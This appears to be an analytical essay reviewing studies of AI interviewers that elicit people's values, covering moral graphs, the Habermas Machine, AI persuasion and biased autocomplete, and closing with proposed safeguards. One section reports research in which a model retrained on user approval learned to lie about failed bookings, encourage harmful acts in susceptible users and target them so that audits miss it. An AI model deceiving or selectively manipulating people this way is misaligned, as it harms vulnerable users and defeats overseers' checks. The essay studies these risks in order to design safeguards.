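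Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's judgements by comparing the answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no effect. This is reassuring about large shifts, but each combination of method and topic had only 20 to 30 participants. On any single question, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily have looked like chance variation. The check could also have missed shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

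They describe the aim of elicitation as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat{f}(s))\right]$$

Here *s* is what the interview produces, such as a transcript, and *C*(*s*) is the time and effort the interview takes. *A* measures the disagreement between the person's judgements *f* and the model's predictions *f̂*(*s*), and *α* and *β* weight these two quantities. The formula treats *f* as fixed, so training a model on it would also reward the model for making people's opinions easier to predict. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 but didn't train it on this formula, so the formula didn't reward it for doing this.

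### Values cards and stories about becoming wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 help people put their values into words and then judge which values were wiser, a method they call moral graph elicitation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

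GPT-4 asked the participant what a chatbot should consider when answering. If they replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask about choices they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then wrote a values card that the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most of those who judged a transition agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. An arrow raises a value's rank more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

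The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The process took a median of 15 minutes per person and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people voted, although nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts.

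The model's choice of question can determine which value a person puts on the card. Suppose the woman deciding about her elderly father takes part. If the model asks about a time when she respected someone's wishes against her own judgement, she may remember letting her grandmother travel alone, and her card will list signs that an old person still wants to decide for himself. If it asks whom she admires, she may name a nurse, and her card will list signs that an old person is struggling. She would probably approve either card, and the later steps use only the card.

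The stories give the model even more influence. GPT-4 picks pairs of values in which the second could plausibly be a wiser version of the first, identifies what the second clarifies about the first, and writes a story that presents the change as a gain in wisdom. Participants therefore read a case for only one direction. Researchers could test how much this matters by writing each story in both directions and randomly assigning each participant to one version. If 70% of one group said that moving from value A to value B had made someone wiser, and 65% of the other group said the same about moving from B to A, most of the agreement would come from the stories.

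Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the stories, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real stories from participants' own conversations instead. The finished graph contained only one small cycle, which is some evidence that the votes were coherent, but GPT-4 had chosen which transitions people voted on.

The high satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone whose values changed during the interview would probably feel well represented too. People who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign that the interview gets past slogans to what people really care about. That may often be true, but for some people "abortion is murder" is a considered conviction, and a list of things to pay attention to leaves it out.

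Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace each value back to a conversation, which is an advantage over a simulation that nobody can check. But the transcript doesn't show how the person would have answered a different question.

### A mediator that drafts statements for a group

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

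About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates an election with these predictions and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank them and write private criticisms of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The members vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

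Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over one by a human mediator, a fellow participant with some training and a financial incentive. Their opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five usually changes the score by 40, so the rise is equivalent to one such change for every five groups. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

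The researchers did more than most to test whether the machine favoured one side. They used another language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority didn't move further towards it. There was also no clear evidence that statements leaning towards "agree" moved people in that direction.

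This last result matters most for steering, because opinions also moved in the same direction across many groups. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the machine's biases didn't cause these shifts, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The estimated effect of a lean towards "agree" was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice that size. The scale also explained only about 41% of the variation in people's own ratings, and such a rough measure makes a real effect harder to detect.

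A balanced statement might also steer people through the arguments it includes, which the scale doesn't measure. Every group used the same machine, so a tendency to include certain arguments could have moved every group in the same direction. But support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, which doesn't suggest a simple political bias. Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so some of the effect probably comes from the procedure itself.

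The machine doesn't check or supply facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such meetings usually include. The machine therefore helps people find what they can agree on, rather than what they would want if they knew more.

### Persuasion on request

An interviewer that also informs people can have much larger effects if someone tells it to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance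 and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

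In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by less than 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The researchers attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when they limited its speed and message length. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was nearly unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up.

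This is awkward for full-information proposals because the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and an interviewer trying to bring people closer to full information would also give them many relevant facts. The AI chose facts that supported one side, but a person who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can't easily tell whether the speaker chose them for that purpose.

What an AI learns about a person during an interview might also help it persuade them, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study which found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another which found that personalisation had only small effects and factual richness mattered more.

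Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A value learner that recorded people's views at the end of the conversation would therefore have stored opinions they mostly no longer held months later.

### Slant in the wording

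A model can also influence people without arguing, for example by suggesting how to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to a later survey about their own attitudes.

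Later experiments extended this to political questions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested biased suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

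The suggestions changed people's attitudes more than reading prepared arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people come to believe what they write. Another comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people writing with an AI shift from searching their memory for ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's ideas. Both are reasons to be cautious about values cards. A participant who edits a card that GPT-4 drafted is evaluating its description of her values, and might have written something quite different if she had started with a blank page.

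The researchers in these experiments introduced the slant on purpose, but a model may also pick one up from its training data. *Reactive Writers* argues that people take up suggestions in the same way whether the bias is explicit or implicit. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased. So a model that interviews someone every month could gradually shift their values toward its own way of describing them.

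The model's wording may mislead others about a person's values even when those values haven't changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats readers' distorted perceptions of a writer who used AI as a separate kind of distortion. This matters for a moral graph because the card is the only information that other participants, and eventually the AI trained on the graph, have about a person's value.

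### Manipulation learned from approval

A model can also learn to manipulate people even when nobody asks it to and its original training discouraged it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that got a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The conversations covered therapy, advice about risky choices, political questions and help with bookings.

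The model learned to do whatever earned approval. When a booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. It learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political opinions. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

The model also learned which users to manipulate. In one version, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In a later test, it could do this without a description of the users as gullible.

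An audit of interviews could easily miss this kind of targeting. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2% of people. If the model shifted each susceptible person's weight on some value by 0.3, the average over everyone would change by only 0.006, which a randomised comparison of averages would probably not detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also didn't distinguish the targeting model from the original.

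Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some cases. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This could be the more worrying result for value learning, because a record of the conversation would then show a user who no longer wanted to go.

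Real people may be harder to exploit than the simulated ones, and the experiments used small models from 2024, so we can't infer from them how often a current chatbot would behave this way. But they do show that training an interviewer on approval is risky. When moral graph participants were asked whether the process had captured what they cared about, 89.1% answered favourably. A developer could easily use answers to that question as a reward, which would train the interviewer to find people who would approve of almost any card.

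### Simulated people and missing tests

Developers might avoid some of these problems by interviewing simulated people, whom they can reset to the same starting point after each interview. However, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, when playing invented characters, imitated people well in choosing articles and judging email addresses but poorly in answering moral questions. Later simulations such as ValueSim use much more information about a particular person, but they still predict only that person's present values.

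The Habermas Machine uses simulation more safely. It predicts people's votes to select a few drafts, but real members then rank those drafts and can criticise the winner. A wrong prediction may keep members from seeing a good draft, but they still judge the selected drafts themselves.

Few studies seem to have tested neutral interviewers directly, by randomly assigning people to different models, question orders or wordings. Li and colleagues varied the type of question but used GPT-4 throughout. The experiment on ten-minute conversations described at the beginning compared talking to a model with not talking to one. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) is a useful step because it studies biased information and flattery in the same randomised experiment, but its subject is a voting system, not people's values. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that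 relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

### Safeguards

An interviewer with no stake in the answer has no incentive to learn the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed. Developers can get closer to this by not rewarding the interviewer for approval, for a particular answer or for a match between its predictions and what the person says afterwards. This would be a substantial improvement, but it wouldn't remove accidental slant. A stake can also be less obvious than a preference for one side. The Habermas Machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse, so it favours agreement regardless of what they agree on.

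Using several independent models would expose slants that they don't share. Suppose each model shifts a person's weight on independence by 0.05 because of habits common to all the models, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10 (these numbers are invented). Averaging the results of four models halves that standard deviation to 0.05 but leaves the common shift unchanged. Also, a single person can't give four fresh interviews, since each would affect the next. It may be better to assign different models to different people at random and treat any gap between the groups as a warning.

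A second model could instead check the first one's questions for bias. It would probably catch an interviewer that lied, but the booking experiment suggests it could miss one that nudged. It might do better with a specific task, such as finding the best argument the interviewer left out.

Disclosure protects people less than one might hope. In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers warned people, either before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, and Scientific American quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, saying that "nothing helped". Disclosure may be more useful to outsiders, who could examine the instructions, the transcripts and the changes people made to their cards. But *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major AI companies know little about how the companies configure their assistants or how often they change them. An auditor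 who approves an interviewer may therefore know little about how it behaves a few months later.

Asking people to review their recorded values later is probably the most promising of these safeguards, because most of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg's experiments had gone within ten months. People should answer the original question again before seeing the model's description, which could revive the model's influence. If their new answer differs from the old one, they can compare the two and decide which to keep. But many decisions must be made sooner than that, and not every influence fades. The study of brief chatbot conversations and moral values mentioned earlier reported lasting changes.

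People also forget what they learned, so a later answer isn't always better. If the woman heard accurate figures in January about the risk of falls and has forgotten them by October, her October answer is less affected by the interviewer but also less informed. The interviewer could remind her of the figures before asking again, but someone would have to choose which ones to repeat.

Two simpler precautions don't require a long wait. The interviewer can ask for a written opinion before it says anything of substance, as the Habermas Machine does, to record what the person thought beforehand. The interviewer can also say less. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%, and a person who gets a dozen claims instead of 37 has a better chance of questioning each one. But shorter messages leave out more, so the interviewer's choice of facts matters more.
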